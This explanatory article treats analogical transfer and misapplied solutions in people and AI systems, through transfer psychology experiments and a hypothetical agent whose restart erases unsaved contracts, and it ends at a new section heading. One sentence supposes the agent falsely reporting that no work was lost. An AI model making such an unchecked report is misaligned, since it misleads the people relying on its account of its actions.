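# Why AI systems misapply learned solutions to superficially similar situations

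## What it means to misapply a learned solution

A person or machine misapplies a learned solution by taking one that worked in an earlier case and using it in a new case where a condition it depends on does not hold. Psychologists study this error as part of research on transfer, which is the use of something learned in one situation in another. AI researchers see it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, and in agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by taking actions such as running commands. Reusing old solutions is usually a good idea because it saves the work of finding new ones, as Bassok (2003) points out in *Analogical Transfer in Problem Solving*, and lets people solve problems they might not otherwise know how to solve. Reuse fails when the new case resembles the old one in ways that do not affect whether the solution works but differs in a way that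 does.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent maintains a company's web services. The image-resizing service has slowed down several times, and each time the agent fixed the problem by restarting it. Restarting worked because a bug kept filling the service's memory with leftover data, and it was harmless because the service keeps nothing in memory that anyone needs. One day the service that staff use to draft contracts slows down, and an alert with the same wording appears on the same dashboard. The agent restarts that service too, which speeds it up immediately but erases forty unsaved contracts that existed only in its memory.

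The image service, with its past restarts, is the source, meaning the past case the solution comes from. The contract service is the target, meaning the new case. Retrieval is recalling the old restarts in response to the new alert, and mapping is matching the parts and relations of one service to those of the other. The wording of the alert and the look of the dashboard are surface similarities, which do not determine whether a solution works. Structural similarity is likeness in the relations that do determine this, above all the causal ones. The two services share some of these relations, since in both a restart empties the memory and restores the speed, but they differ in what else the memory holds.

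Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, count a feature of a problem as structural if it is causally relevant to reaching the goal, and as surface if it is not. Their example is the radiation problem, in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. If only one ray source is available, almost everything about the problem stays the same, but the plan no longer works as it stands. Holyoak and Koh call this a structure-violating difference. They add that the old solution may still help, because a device that spreads the single beam and redirects it could restore a kind of convergence. Similarly, the agent could have saved the contracts and then restarted.

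The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory instead draws the line by form, separating attributes of single objects from relations between objects. That works less well here. Gentner and Markman (1997) note that a ball's colour can be described as either an attribute or a relation, and so can "holds unsaved work". The causal criterion gives a firmer answer, but only once the goal is fixed. For example, if the company wanted only a fast service, the restart was a success.

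### The steps of transfer

Applying a past solution to a new situation involves several steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, list six on which researchers broadly agree: retrieve a past case, match it to the new one, carry inferences over, adapt them, judge whether the analogy is sound, and abstract what the cases have in common. They treat adaptation and abstraction as optional.

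Retrieval fails when it brings up a case that only looks like the new one, or misses a case that would help. Matching fails when it pairs things that play different roles. Gentner and Markman illustrate this with the proportion 1:3::3:9, where the correct pairing puts 1 with 3 and 3 with 9, even though the two 3s look like the obvious pair. The agent makes this kind of mistake if it treats everything in the contract service's memory as the counterpart of the image service's leftovers.

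Carrying inferences over means using what is known about the source to fill in what is unknown about the target. Restarting the image service emptied its memory and did no harm, so the inference is that restarting the contract service will also empty its memory, which is true, and do no harm, which is false. The same process produces both conclusions and gives no sign of which is false. Gentner and Markman therefore describe such inferences as "only guesses" that must be checked separately. Adaptation would then change the old procedure to fit the target, in this case by saving the contracts before the restart. An adaptation error would be to run the old commands unchanged.

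A wrong inference ought to be caught when its soundness is checked. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, says that inferences must be structurally consistent, must not contradict what is already known about the target, and should be relevant to the goal if there is one. But an inference cannot contradict information that nobody has gathered. If the agent's description of the contract service never mentions unsaved work, the inference that a restart is harmless passes the check. This omission belongs to the first step in Holyoak and Koh's list, building a representation of the source and target.

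An agent can also check the wrong thing. After the restart it might measure the response time, find it normal and close the incident. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents that reuse memories from other kinds of programming task, describes a similar pattern in which some agents relied on superficial checks instead of the formal criteria and missed parts of the specification. The study attributes the main types of failure it found to retrieving the wrong memory and to failing to adapt the memory to the new task.

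Finally, a system can abstract a rule that is too broad or too narrow. "Restart slow services" is too broad because it extends a few harmless successes to every service in the company. "Restart the image service" is too narrow to help with any other service. A better rule keeps the condition that made the restarts harmless, as in "restart a slow service once anything of value in its memory is safe."

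The outcome alone seldom shows which step failed, because the contracts are lost in every version of the story. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) connect this psychology to research on language models and stress that the steps depend on each other and can happen at the same time. The list is best read as an account of what good transfer requires, because a neural network may have no separate part that does the matching or the checking.

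### Four combinations of similarity

Surface and structural similarity can vary independently, which gives four combinations. The table uses Gentner and Markman's names for them, and its cases extend the invented example.

| | High structural similarity | Low structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **High surface similarity** | *Literal similarity.* Another image service slows down because of the same fault. Restarting it works. | *Mere appearance.* The contract service slows down. The agent applies the wrong solution and destroys work. |
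| **Low surface similarity** | *Analogy.* A warehouse robot freezes because old map data has filled its memory. A restart would work, but the agent never thinks of it and misses a useful solution. | *Anomaly.* A customer disputes a bill. The old restarts neither come up nor help. |

Errors come from two of the four cells. In the mere-appearance cell, a case looks like one where the solution works, but its structure rules that solution out. The solution would work in the analogy cell, but nothing on the surface suggests it. This second kind of error is much harder to notice because an untried solution produces no failure that can be traced back to it.

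Both axes are continuous, and the contract service is not at the extreme of mere appearance. Gentner and Markman's example of mere appearance is a planet compared with a round ball, and few people would base a plan on that resemblance. The contract service shares nearly all the relevant relations with the image service but breaks one. Cases like this are probably more dangerous, because most of what the agent infers about them is true.

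According to Gentner, people and other systems rely on surface likeness because in ordinary life it often goes together with relational likeness, so a case that looks similar tends to supply a useful solution. Experiments on human memory are consistent with this habit, since people mostly recalled cases that looked like the new one. An agent that requires a closer match before reusing a solution will misapply fewer solutions, but it will also miss more that would have worked. A test made up entirely of mere-appearance cases measures only the misapplications, and it doesn't show how often such cases occur in ordinary work.

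### Where an AI system holds a solution

People hold past solutions in memory. An AI system can hold its past solutions in three places, which *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls parametric memory, working memory and explicit external memory.

Parametric memory is the model's weights, the large set of numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts until the network gives good answers. Training compresses patterns from an enormous body of text into these numbers, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. The weights contain no list of past cases to look through. Saying that a model "retrieves" a famous puzzle from its weights means that its output shows the puzzle's influence.

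A model's working memory is its current input: the instructions, the conversation so far and any worked examples. The model can learn a method from those examples without its weights changing, and the method can be the wrong one. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes an experiment in which all 16 worked examples followed a single template, while other templates in the test inverted its spatial logic. Accuracy on the inverted templates fell from 7.35% without examples to 3.75% with them. The model could barely do the task even without examples, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measure of its size.

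External memory is a separate store of records, such as a database of past incidents, which the system searches when it receives a new task. Often it searches by similarity, using software that converts each record into a list of numbers and returns the records whose numbers are closest to those of the new task. *STRATA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from stored experience, describes how this can fail on one family of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks. An agent retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal. It followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one underlying model and −80 with another, while an agent with no memory solved the task. The paper presents this as its clearest example, so it is little evidence of how common the failure is.

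The result is also a clear case of negative transfer, a term with two uses. Bassok uses it for any attempt to apply a solution to a problem that is not analogous. The term is also used comparatively, to mean that earlier learning made performance on a new task worse than it would otherwise have been. Showing this requires a control, which here is the agent without memory. A system that would have failed anyway can misapply a solution without showing negative transfer in the comparative sense.

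Where the solution is stored affects how easily engineers can find and correct it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, rates external stores as the easiest to inspect, correct and delete from, and weights as the hardest to audit. If the restart habit came from an incident log, an engineer can find the entry and add a warning to it, but if it came from training, there is no entry to find. The store and the weights also work together, since a record fetched from the store goes into the current input and the weights then shape what the model does with it.

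### Errors that look the same from outside

Misapplying a learned solution differs from hallucinating because it requires no falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treats them as a special case of the errors models make. Everything the agent had on record about the image service was true. If it later reported, without checking, that no work had been lost, it would be inventing a fact as well as misapplying a solution.

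The boundary is less clear for errors in which a model has the right knowledge but fails to use it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort confident wrong answers by asking the same question again in other words, with other instructions or with other settings for generating the answer. If any version brings out the right answer, they class the error as a semantic illusion, and if none does, as a confabulation. The first term recalls how people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. Such errors closely resemble misapplication, but the test may not catch every misapplied solution. A paraphrase of a famous puzzle is still recognisable as that puzzle, so a misapplied solution could survive every rewording and be classed as a confabulation, as if the model lacked the knowledge.

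Distraction is also different from misapplying a learned solution. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added useless material to the input without changing the tasks. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when they added random documents, and to 48.0 when they added text written to resemble the question. All seven models in the study did worst with the text that resembled the question. Resemblance does harm here too, but the right response was to ignore the added text, whereas the unsaved contracts were the fact the agent most needed to take into account.

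Models also differ considerably in how easily they are distracted. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept a four-step deduction fixed while adding irrelevant rules. Most of the models tested stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, but one fell to 65% accuracy with 64, while another still had perfect accuracy with 128. Because the deduction stays the same, this kind of design can distinguish distraction from an inability to reason.

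The remaining explanation is lack of skill. The agent may not understand that unsaved work disappears when a program stops, in which case the image service had nothing to do with the loss. We can test this by giving the agent a problem with the same logic but no resemblance to the image service, such as a frozen drawing program with an unsaved picture in it and no alert or dashboard. If the agent reliably rescues the picture before closing the program, but still restarts the contract service without saving, then it has the skill, and the resemblance to the image service is the likely cause. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using simplified versions of famous puzzles, and every model they tested did better once the wording and setting were new.

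A system that reliably solves the disguised version has the skill, but failure does not show that it lacks the skill, because the new wording may be harder to follow or may resemble another familiar case that also misleads the system. The kind of wrong answer can help identify the cause. A system that is misapplying a solution should tend to give the answer that was right for the source, whereas one that cannot do the task may go wrong in any number of ways.

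## What people recall when a new case resembles an old one

In the early 1980s the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave college students the radiation problem about the doctor, the tumour and the rays. Some had first read a story about a general who has to capture a fortress. The general divides the army into small units and sends them along several roads at once to converge on it, and the doctor can likewise make several weak rays converge on the tumour. About 10% of students thought of this solution without reading any story, and about 30% did so after reading about the general. Once the experimenters told students that the story might help, about 75% solved the problem.

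The hint did not explain how an army resembles a ray, so anyone who solved the problem only after the hint must already have had the story in memory and been able to match its parts to those of the medical problem. Gentner and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to accessing the memory, not storing it. On these figures, roughly 45% of students could use the story but did not think of it without the hint, and another 25% failed even with it. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, put success after the hint at 80 to 90%, which would make the retrieval gap wider.

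Even the 30% may overstate spontaneous recall. Holyoak and Koh concede that students who read a story and then get a problem in the same session may guess that the two belong together. When other experimenters separated the story from the problem with a delay or a change of setting, they found no transfer.

### Lasers, ultrasound and fragile glass

People recall an old case much more easily when it is more like the new one. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem and 10 whose textbooks did not. Both groups came to a laboratory three to seven days after the first group had discussed the problem in class, and nobody mentioned the course. They tried to work out how to repair the filament of a sealed lightbulb with a laser that, at full strength, would break the glass. In the first group, 81% suggested aiming several weak lasers from different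 directions, compared with 10% in the second.

A laser resembles an X-ray more than an army does, but the glass around the filament also plays the same role as the tissue around the tumour, so this result does not show which kind of similarity caused it. Holyoak and Koh's second experiment separated the two, using the lightbulb story as the source and the radiation problem as the target. It varied surface similarity by featuring either lasers or ultrasound in the story. It varied structural similarity by giving one of two reasons for using several machines, either that a strong beam would break the glass or that no single machine was strong enough. All four versions described the same solution.

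| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved before the hint | Solved before or after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing either the instrument or the reason cut success by about half. After the hint, the instrument no longer mattered (68% for lasers, 64% for ultrasound), but the reason still did (78% for fragile glass, 54% for weak machines). Surface similarity thus affected whether people thought of the story, while structural similarity also affected whether they could use it.

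Holyoak and Koh explain the first column by saying that activation adds up. Each feature of the target that a person attends to activates stored cases that share it, and a case comes to mind when its total activation passes some threshold. They rightly call the results preliminary, because each group had only 15 or 16 people and the experiment made only one change of each kind. A change of instrument and a change of constraint also can't be compared on a common scale, so a bigger change of either kind might have outweighed the other. The same problem affects the whole later debate about which kind of similarity is stronger.

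### The hawk stories

Someone trying to solve a problem may recall an old story, decide it is useless and never mention it. To measure recall separately from that judgement, Gentner and colleagues gave people no problem to solve and just asked them what a story reminded them of.

In their first experiment, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read 32 short stories, 18 sources and 14 fillers. About a week later they read 18 new stories, each a variation on one of the sources, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind, in as much detail as they could. In one source, an old hawk named Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. The hunter shoots at her and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and offers him a few, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

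Each student got six new stories of each of three kinds. All three kinds shared their main events, such as an attack, a gift and a promise, with the source. Afterwards the students rated each pair of stories from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well conclusions drawn from one would hold for the other.

| New story | What it shares with the hawk story | Sources recalled (all stories of this kind) | Soundness (all stories of this kind) |
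|---|---|---|---|
| *Surface match.* An eagle gives a sportsman tail feathers so that he will promise not to attack eagles. He later shoots her with a bolt that carries her own feathers. | Characters and events | .78 | 2.80 |
| *Analogy.* A country survives a badly aimed missile attack, realises that its neighbour wants its computers and offers to sell it some. The neighbour promises never to attack again. | Events and causal structure | .44 | 4.40 |
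| *Events only.* A country sells its neighbour a computer in return for a promise of peace. The neighbour later attacks with missiles that the computer guides. | Events | .25 | 2.74 |

The students most often recalled the stories that they themselves considered a poor basis for conclusions. This can lead to misapplied solutions. The eagle's story is the better reminder of the hawk's, even though trading feathers for safety works for the hawk and gets the eagle killed.

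The next three experiments dealt with other explanations. Experiment 2 showed that overall similarity cannot explain what people recalled. Gentner and colleagues added a fourth kind of story, which matched the source in characters, events and causal structure, and asked separate groups to rate similarity and soundness. Recall was .56 for these full matches, .53 for surface matches, .12 for analogies and .09 for stories that matched only in events. But raters considered the analogies more similar to their sources than the surface matches were (4.09 against 3.40). The soundness instructions no longer warned about superficial resemblance, and raters still judged analogies far sounder than surface matches.

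A surface match might also work by suggesting a plot. Someone who reads about a country invading its neighbour may infer the usual causes of war, and those causes, rather than the countries, might remind them of the source. Experiment 3 therefore included stories that shared only objects with their sources. For a source about three countries at war, the new story had three countries competing for tourists. Readers recalled 17% of the sources when only objects were shared, 7% when the new story was an analogy, and 52% when it was an ordinary surface match, which shared events as well as objects. Shared objects can therefore prompt more recall than shared structure even without a plot to help, but they are much less effective without shared events.

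Experiment 4 tested whether readers had taken in the causal structure. A week after reading the sources, one group chose between two new stories that resembled a source equally in characters and events, only one of which shared its causal structure. They picked that one 82% of the time, so they had remembered the structure. A second group, which had read the same sources under the same instructions, chose between an analogy and an events-only match, neither of which had the source's characters. They did no better than chance, at 55%, probably because nothing in the new stories reminded them of the source, so they had nothing to compare the stories with.

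These experiments are strong evidence that people can store a causal structure and still fail to recall it from a structural cue. How often this happens is uncertain, since recall of analogies ranged from .44 in the first experiment to .07 in the third. Shared structure improved recall noticeably in the first experiment but hardly at all in the second.

They also measured remindings, and people don't always act on what they are reminded of, though some do. Holyoak and Koh describe an experiment by Thomas Gilovich in which people proposed responses to imaginary political crises, and superficial resemblances to real historical events influenced their proposals. The hawk readers could tell a sound match from an unsound one, but not everyone can. Gentner and colleagues discuss a 1987 study in which Stephen Reed asked people how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another. The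 participants gave a lot of weight to surface similarity, and sometimes preferred a problem that looked similar but needed a different method to one that looked different but needed the same method. Everyone understands promises and betrayals, but judging whether two algebra problems share a method requires some knowledge of algebra.

### A model with a cheap first stage

Forbus and colleagues use a computer model called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen", to explain why a memory that holds causal structure makes so little use of it when searching. A full structural comparison requires working out which part of one case corresponds to which part of another, and doing this for everything in memory would take too long. The model therefore uses a quick comparison to discard almost everything, then runs the full comparison on what is left.

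It starts from a description of each case as a set of statements, such as "leftover data causes slowness". For every case it counts how often each term appears, whether the term names a relation, such as "causes", or an attribute, such as "slow". The resulting list of counts is the case's content vector. When a new case arrives, the model compares its vector with every vector in memory. It multiplies the two counts for each term, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors, so that long descriptions don't win merely by being long:

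score = (t₁m₁ + t₂m₂ + … + tₙmₙ) / (length of t × length of m)

Here t is the vector of the new case, m is the vector of a case in memory, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The model keeps the highest-scoring case and any others that score within 10% of it.

Only these cases reach the second stage, a program called the structure-mapping engine. It pairs up statements that use the same relation, then combines the pairs into a consistent mapping, in which each item has at most one partner and matching relations have matching arguments. It scores connected chains of relations higher than isolated matches. The program then carries inferences over to the target, and the model again keeps the best case and any others that score within 10% of it.

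Suppose the agent that needs to restart the contract service knows this time that the service holds unsaved work, and its memory contains two past cases. In one, it restarted the image service without harm. In the other, a laboratory freezer had stopped cooling because ice had built up. Switching the freezer off would clear the ice but spoil the samples inside, so a technician moved the samples first. The freezer is the true analogue, and the agent can learn from it to save the work before restarting the service.

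| Term | Contract service (target) | Image service | Freezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| service | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| alert | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dashboard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| slow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| freezer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| causes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| valuable contents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Length of vector* | 3 | 2.24 | 2.65 |

"Causes" counts twice for the contract service because leftover data causes the slowness and a restart causes the loss of work. It counts twice for the freezer for the same kind of reason. The image service scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / (3 × 2.24) = 0.89, and the freezer scores (4 + 1) / (3 × 2.65) = 0.63. The cut-off is 90% of the best score, or 0.80, so the model drops the freezer. The second stage then compares the contract service only with the image service. However carefully it matches the two, it cannot suggest moving the valuable contents first, because that idea comes from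 the freezer case.

The first stage counts relations but ignores how they fit together, so "a restart causes a loss" and "a loss causes a restart" produce the same vector. Causal terms also do little to narrow the search because they appear in descriptions of almost anything, while "dashboard" appears in only a few. Many AI agents search their stored records by similarity in a way that resembles this stage.

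To test the model, Forbus and colleagues encoded nine sets of hawk-style stories and put all four variants of each source into memory, for a total of 36 stories. They then presented each source as the new case. The analogy reached the second stage for only a third of the sources and passed it for 22%. The surface match reached that stage for 78% and passed it for 44%, while the full match reached and passed it for 78%. People also recalled the full match most often, then the surface match, then the analogy. A rival program called ARCS, which builds a network of links between the new case and related items in memory, did not reproduce this order and ranked the events-only version of the hawk story above the surface match.

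The agreement shows that a two-stage search can produce the human pattern. It doesn't prove that human memory works this way, because the model matched the order of the results but not the rates, and it had far fewer stories to search than a person has memories. The model also always returns something, whereas people often report that nothing comes to mind. Its results depend on the terms a researcher uses to describe each story. Gentner and Forbus (2025) acknowledge that researchers wrote most of the early descriptions for the structure-mapping engine by hand, though for the past two decades other programs have usually generated them.

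### The dispute over surface similarity

Researchers in France and Switzerland argue that the hawk experiments underestimated the role of structure in recall because the surface matches were not purely superficial. The hawk and the eagle both give feathers to a man with a bow to secure a promise of safety, and their stories differ mainly at the end. The eagle story might be a good reminder because it shares much of the plot as well as the characters. This objection has less force against the objects-only stories of Experiment 3, which shared almost no relations with their sources and were still better reminders than the analogies.

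Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, had participants read several stories and then a target that shared only its surface with one of them and only its structure with another. In one target, the owner of a pizza truck gives generous advice about dough to a rival who has parked nearby, and the grateful rival moves his truck elsewhere. The structural match, or analogue, had the same plot but involved two girls who like the same boy. The surface match was about two pizza makers in Italian costume who later change into German costume and sell sausages. The researchers used soundness ratings to check that the surface matches shared no structure with the targets. Across three experiments, including one with more surface matches in memory, people mostly recalled the analogue. They did so 80% of the time,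 nearly four times as often as they recalled the surface match, according to Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020), in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*.

Trench and colleagues accept that a surface match should not share the target's plot, but object that the pizza story also had no events in common with the target and only a few objects. They think this gave the analogue too much of an advantage, so they controlled how much each story shared with the target. Their objects-only match shared as many objects or properties with the target as the analogue shared relevant relations. A stronger surface match shared that many objects and that many events, but the events were connected differently.

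One target story is about a tennis player who brags about his girlfriend until an irritated friend invites her to a party and later begins a relationship with her. In the analogue, a scientist brags about a theory until a student steals it. In the stronger surface match, a footballer's wife leaves him for a teammate after a party, and he starts bragging about having been married to her only after she leaves. In the objects-only match, a footballer owes money to a beautiful woman. A second experiment used more remote analogues, such as a rich family that enjoys its playground in full view of poor neighbours, who use it without permission when the family goes on holiday.

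| Recall in Trench and colleagues' experiments | Analogue against objects and events | Analogue against objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 53% against 96% | 76% against 59% |
| Experiment 2 (more remote analogues) | 28% against 97% | 71% against 72% |

People recalled the analogues much less often than stories that shared both objects and events, and about as often as stories that shared only objects. Competition also reduced recall of the analogues, since people recalled the same remote analogues 71% of the time in one condition and 28% in the other. These rates are much higher than in the hawk experiments, perhaps because participants wrote out each story from memory soon after reading it and took the recall test after a short break instead of a week. The quotas also don't make the comparison entirely even. A story that shares one set of objects and an equal set of events has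 twice as many shared elements as the quota for the analogue, although the analogue also shares the causal links between its events.

Both groups then moved away from written stories. Minervino and Trench (2024), in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, used popular films and widely shared public events that participants had followed closely before the experiment. Participants again recalled surface matches more than distant analogs. For example, a target about scientists who try to reproduce earthquakes while a firefighter watches from a helicopter reminded people more of *San Andreas*, in which a firefighter flies a helicopter during an earthquake, than of *Jurassic Park*, in which people recreate dinosaurs.

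Raynal, Clément and Sander replied the same year in *The role of surface and structural similarities in the retrieval of realistic perceptual events* (2024). They argue that few people have a ready-made idea of "reproducing dangerous natural phenomena" under which they might have filed *Jurassic Park*. They also find that the Argentine surface matches still share some structure with their targets. In one set, the target and its surface match both involve a woman who needs a repair but has little money. In their own experiment, 129 people watched six video clips of about half a minute each and then a new one. In one of the new clips, a birthday guest finds a hair on her slice of cake and passes it to someone else so that she can take the last clean slice. People recalled clips with the same structure in another setting more often than clips with the same setting and a different structure.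 A follow-up without the structural match confirmed that the setting was a strong enough cue for people to recall a good number of clips.

In *Accessing distant analogues over surface matches*, Trench, Tavernini and Minervino (2025) repeated the comparison and got much the same result as in 2020. This time, though, they described the stories people recalled more often as having "partial structural similarities" too slight to support useful inferences. That concedes much of the other side's point, and the two groups now disagree mostly about what to call a story that shares its objects, its events and some of its structure with the target.

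For misapplied solutions, cases that combine both kinds of similarity matter more than which kind alone better prompts recall. The image service is such a case for the contract service, and the Argentine experiments suggest that people recall such cases much more readily than remote analogues. In its own later work, the Geneva group also found that people recall memories combining both kinds of similarity first, when they have them.

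### What a person's knowledge changes

Sander's group in Geneva argues that what people recall depends mainly on what they already know. In its view, people sort everyday events into familiar categories, such as making an excuse or putting something off, and a new event reminds them of old ones in the same category. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2018), in *Structural similarity superiority in a free-recall reminding paradigm*, gave students one sentence, either about someone who keeps putting off buying a lightbulb or about someone who pretends to have forgotten their glasses to get out of an exhibition. The students then reported their own memories. Of 312 memories, 46.1% shared only the structure of the sentence, 27.6% shared only its surface and 11.9% shared both. The study did not control for what the students already had in memory, so structural matches may have been more common partly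 because most people have more memories of putting things off than of lightbulbs.

*Bridging the "retrieval gap"* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026) examined how the setting of a new case affects what people recall. When the new case combined a structure with its usual setting, such as an excuse to avoid meeting someone for coffee, people most often recalled memories that shared both. When the setting was unusual, such as an excuse to avoid an art exhibition, few people would have a memory that matched both, and they recalled more memories that shared only the structure than memories that shared only the setting. People thus seem to recall a close match if they have one, and otherwise to rely on the structure if they have a category for it.

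Raynal and Sander generalise this conclusion in a review of about a hundred studies from the past fifty years. According to the university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?*, people tend to recall cases by structure when a familiar category is available and by surface cues when none is. The release presents this as the end of the debate, which is premature because Raynal and Sander belong to one of the two sides, and Gentner restated the opposite generalisation, that people tend to retrieve by surface features, in the same year.

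There is also evidence that knowing a category is not enough for people to recall cases that fit it. In a 2013 experiment by Anja Jamrozik and Dedre Gentner, discussed by Raynal and colleagues in 2018, people read stories that fitted categories such as reciprocity. They still recalled stories by their surface features unless the experimenters had named the category alongside the story. Trench and colleagues give less weight to familiarity and more to how abstract a description has to become before two cases look alike. Their remote analogues, which matched only at a more general level, were harder to recall when a strong surface match competed with them. What people are doing with the new case may also matter, since Rivas and Trench found that a competing surface match did not hinder recall of analogues when people were trying to come up with hypotheses.

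Expertise affects both recall and judgement. Holyoak and Koh expect experts to recall better sources because they can tell which features of a problem are causally relevant and use those to search their memory. In an earlier study with six-year-olds, by contrast, a seemingly minor surface difference made an analogy harder to use, even after the experimenters told the children to use it. Gentner and colleagues cite Laura Novick's work with mathematics students, in which experts recalled structurally similar problems more often than novices did and rejected misleading ones faster.

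MAC/FAC can account for this without changing its search. Gentner and colleagues conjecture that experts describe many cases in a field with the same relational terms, which enter the content vectors and make structurally similar cases easier to find. Suppose an experienced engineer thinks of both the contract service and the freezer as "destructive resets", and this term appears twice in each description. The freezer's score rises from 0.63 to 0.75, while the image service's falls from 0.89 to 0.74. Both cases now reach the second stage, where MAC/FAC can select between them by structural match.

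The benefit depends on choosing the right term. An engineer who files both services under "memory leak, fixed by restart" has also used an accurate structural category. But it leaves out what else the memory held, so the engineer recalls the image service even more readily, and the category does nothing to save the contracts.

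## How practised methods lead people astray

Recalling an unsuitable solution does no harm if the person notices that it doesn't fit. To study whether people notice, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked them to measure out an amount of water using three jars of known sizes. He had them use one method several times in a row, so that it was sure to come to mind. In 1942 Luchins gave the name *Einstellung*, or mental set, to the resulting tendency to keep using a practised method when a better one exists or the practised one no longer works.

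In the first practice problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The same method solves all five practice problems. It also solves the two critical problems that follow, but so does a shorter method. Only the shorter method solves the next problem, called the extinction problem. The series ends with two more critical problems.

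| Problem | Jars | Goal | Practised method | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | none |
| Critical | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42 | 28 − 3 = 25 |

*Einstellungs-Effekte* (Luchins and Luchins, 1996) gives results for 79 Brooklyn College students from the 1942 study. They used the practised method for 82% of their answers to the first two critical problems, and 56% of them failed the extinction problem. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) puts the failure rate at 64%, compared with 5% in a control group that skipped the practice problems. The two failure rates may come from different samples, though 64% is also the Luchins figure for use of the practised method on the last two critical problems. Either way, practice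 made most people fail a problem that almost everyone could solve without it, which is negative transfer in the comparative sense.

### Inefficient answers and wrong ones

Someone who uses the long method on a critical problem still gets the right amount of water, so they have not misapplied it, and they may not even have wasted time. Shulman (1951) points out in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* that a practised person can carry out the long method in seconds and would probably need longer to find the short one.

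On the extinction problem the long method gives 42 units instead of 25, so anyone who uses it there has misapplied it. But not everyone who failed made that mistake. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that many participants said the problem was insoluble. Presumably they had noticed that the practised method gave the wrong amount, but they still didn't think of taking 3 from 28. People can therefore check the old solution and correctly reject it, yet still fail to find another.

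Luchins had said that practice problems beyond the first made no difference. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) varied the amount of practice among 81 students.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
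| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

After ten practice problems, nobody used the short method on both critical problems, yet everyone found it on the extinction problem, where the long method no longer worked. A test with only critical problems would have shown that this group had a very strong mental set, but not that the set caused no wrong answers. After forty practice problems, more than half of the students failed the extinction problem. The groups were small, averaging fewer than 14 people, and the trend on the extinction problem only just reached statistical significance.

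The strength of the effect also varies between populations. Luchins and Luchins compared the 1942 students with 54 students tested for the 1996 report who had also used the long method on the last two practice problems. The newer students used it for 56% of their answers to the first two critical problems, and only 14% failed the extinction problem. Luchins and Luchins suggest that more of the newer students were studying technical subjects, that schools relied less on drill than before, and that students had less faith in the methods teachers showed them. Some may also have read about the experiment.

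### Familiar stories with the wrong principle

Luchins's problems all look alike, so they can't separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of repetition. Brian Ross separated the two in a 1984 study that Gentner and colleagues discuss. He taught people six principles of probability, each with its own story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. In later problems, a familiar story line helped people if they had learned it with the principle the problem required, and hurt them if they had learned it with a different one.

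A practised method can fail after a small change to the problem. Suppose a drunk tries five keys at random, one of which opens his door, and keeps forgetting which ones he has tried. The chance that he first succeeds on the third try is 4/5 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.128. If he instead sets aside each key that fails, the chance is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.2. A student who learned the first calculation with this story will probably think of it again in the second case, where it gives the wrong answer.

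Ross's result means that surface similarity can help or mislead, depending on how consistently the same story has gone with the same principle in the past. A learner who has seen only one pairing of story and principle cannot tell whether it will hold.

In Laura Novick's 1988 study, experts still recalled misleading problems, but they rejected them faster than novices did. A misleading reminder may therefore only slow an expert down, and a researcher who scored only the final answers would miss it.

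### Chess players who stopped at a good move

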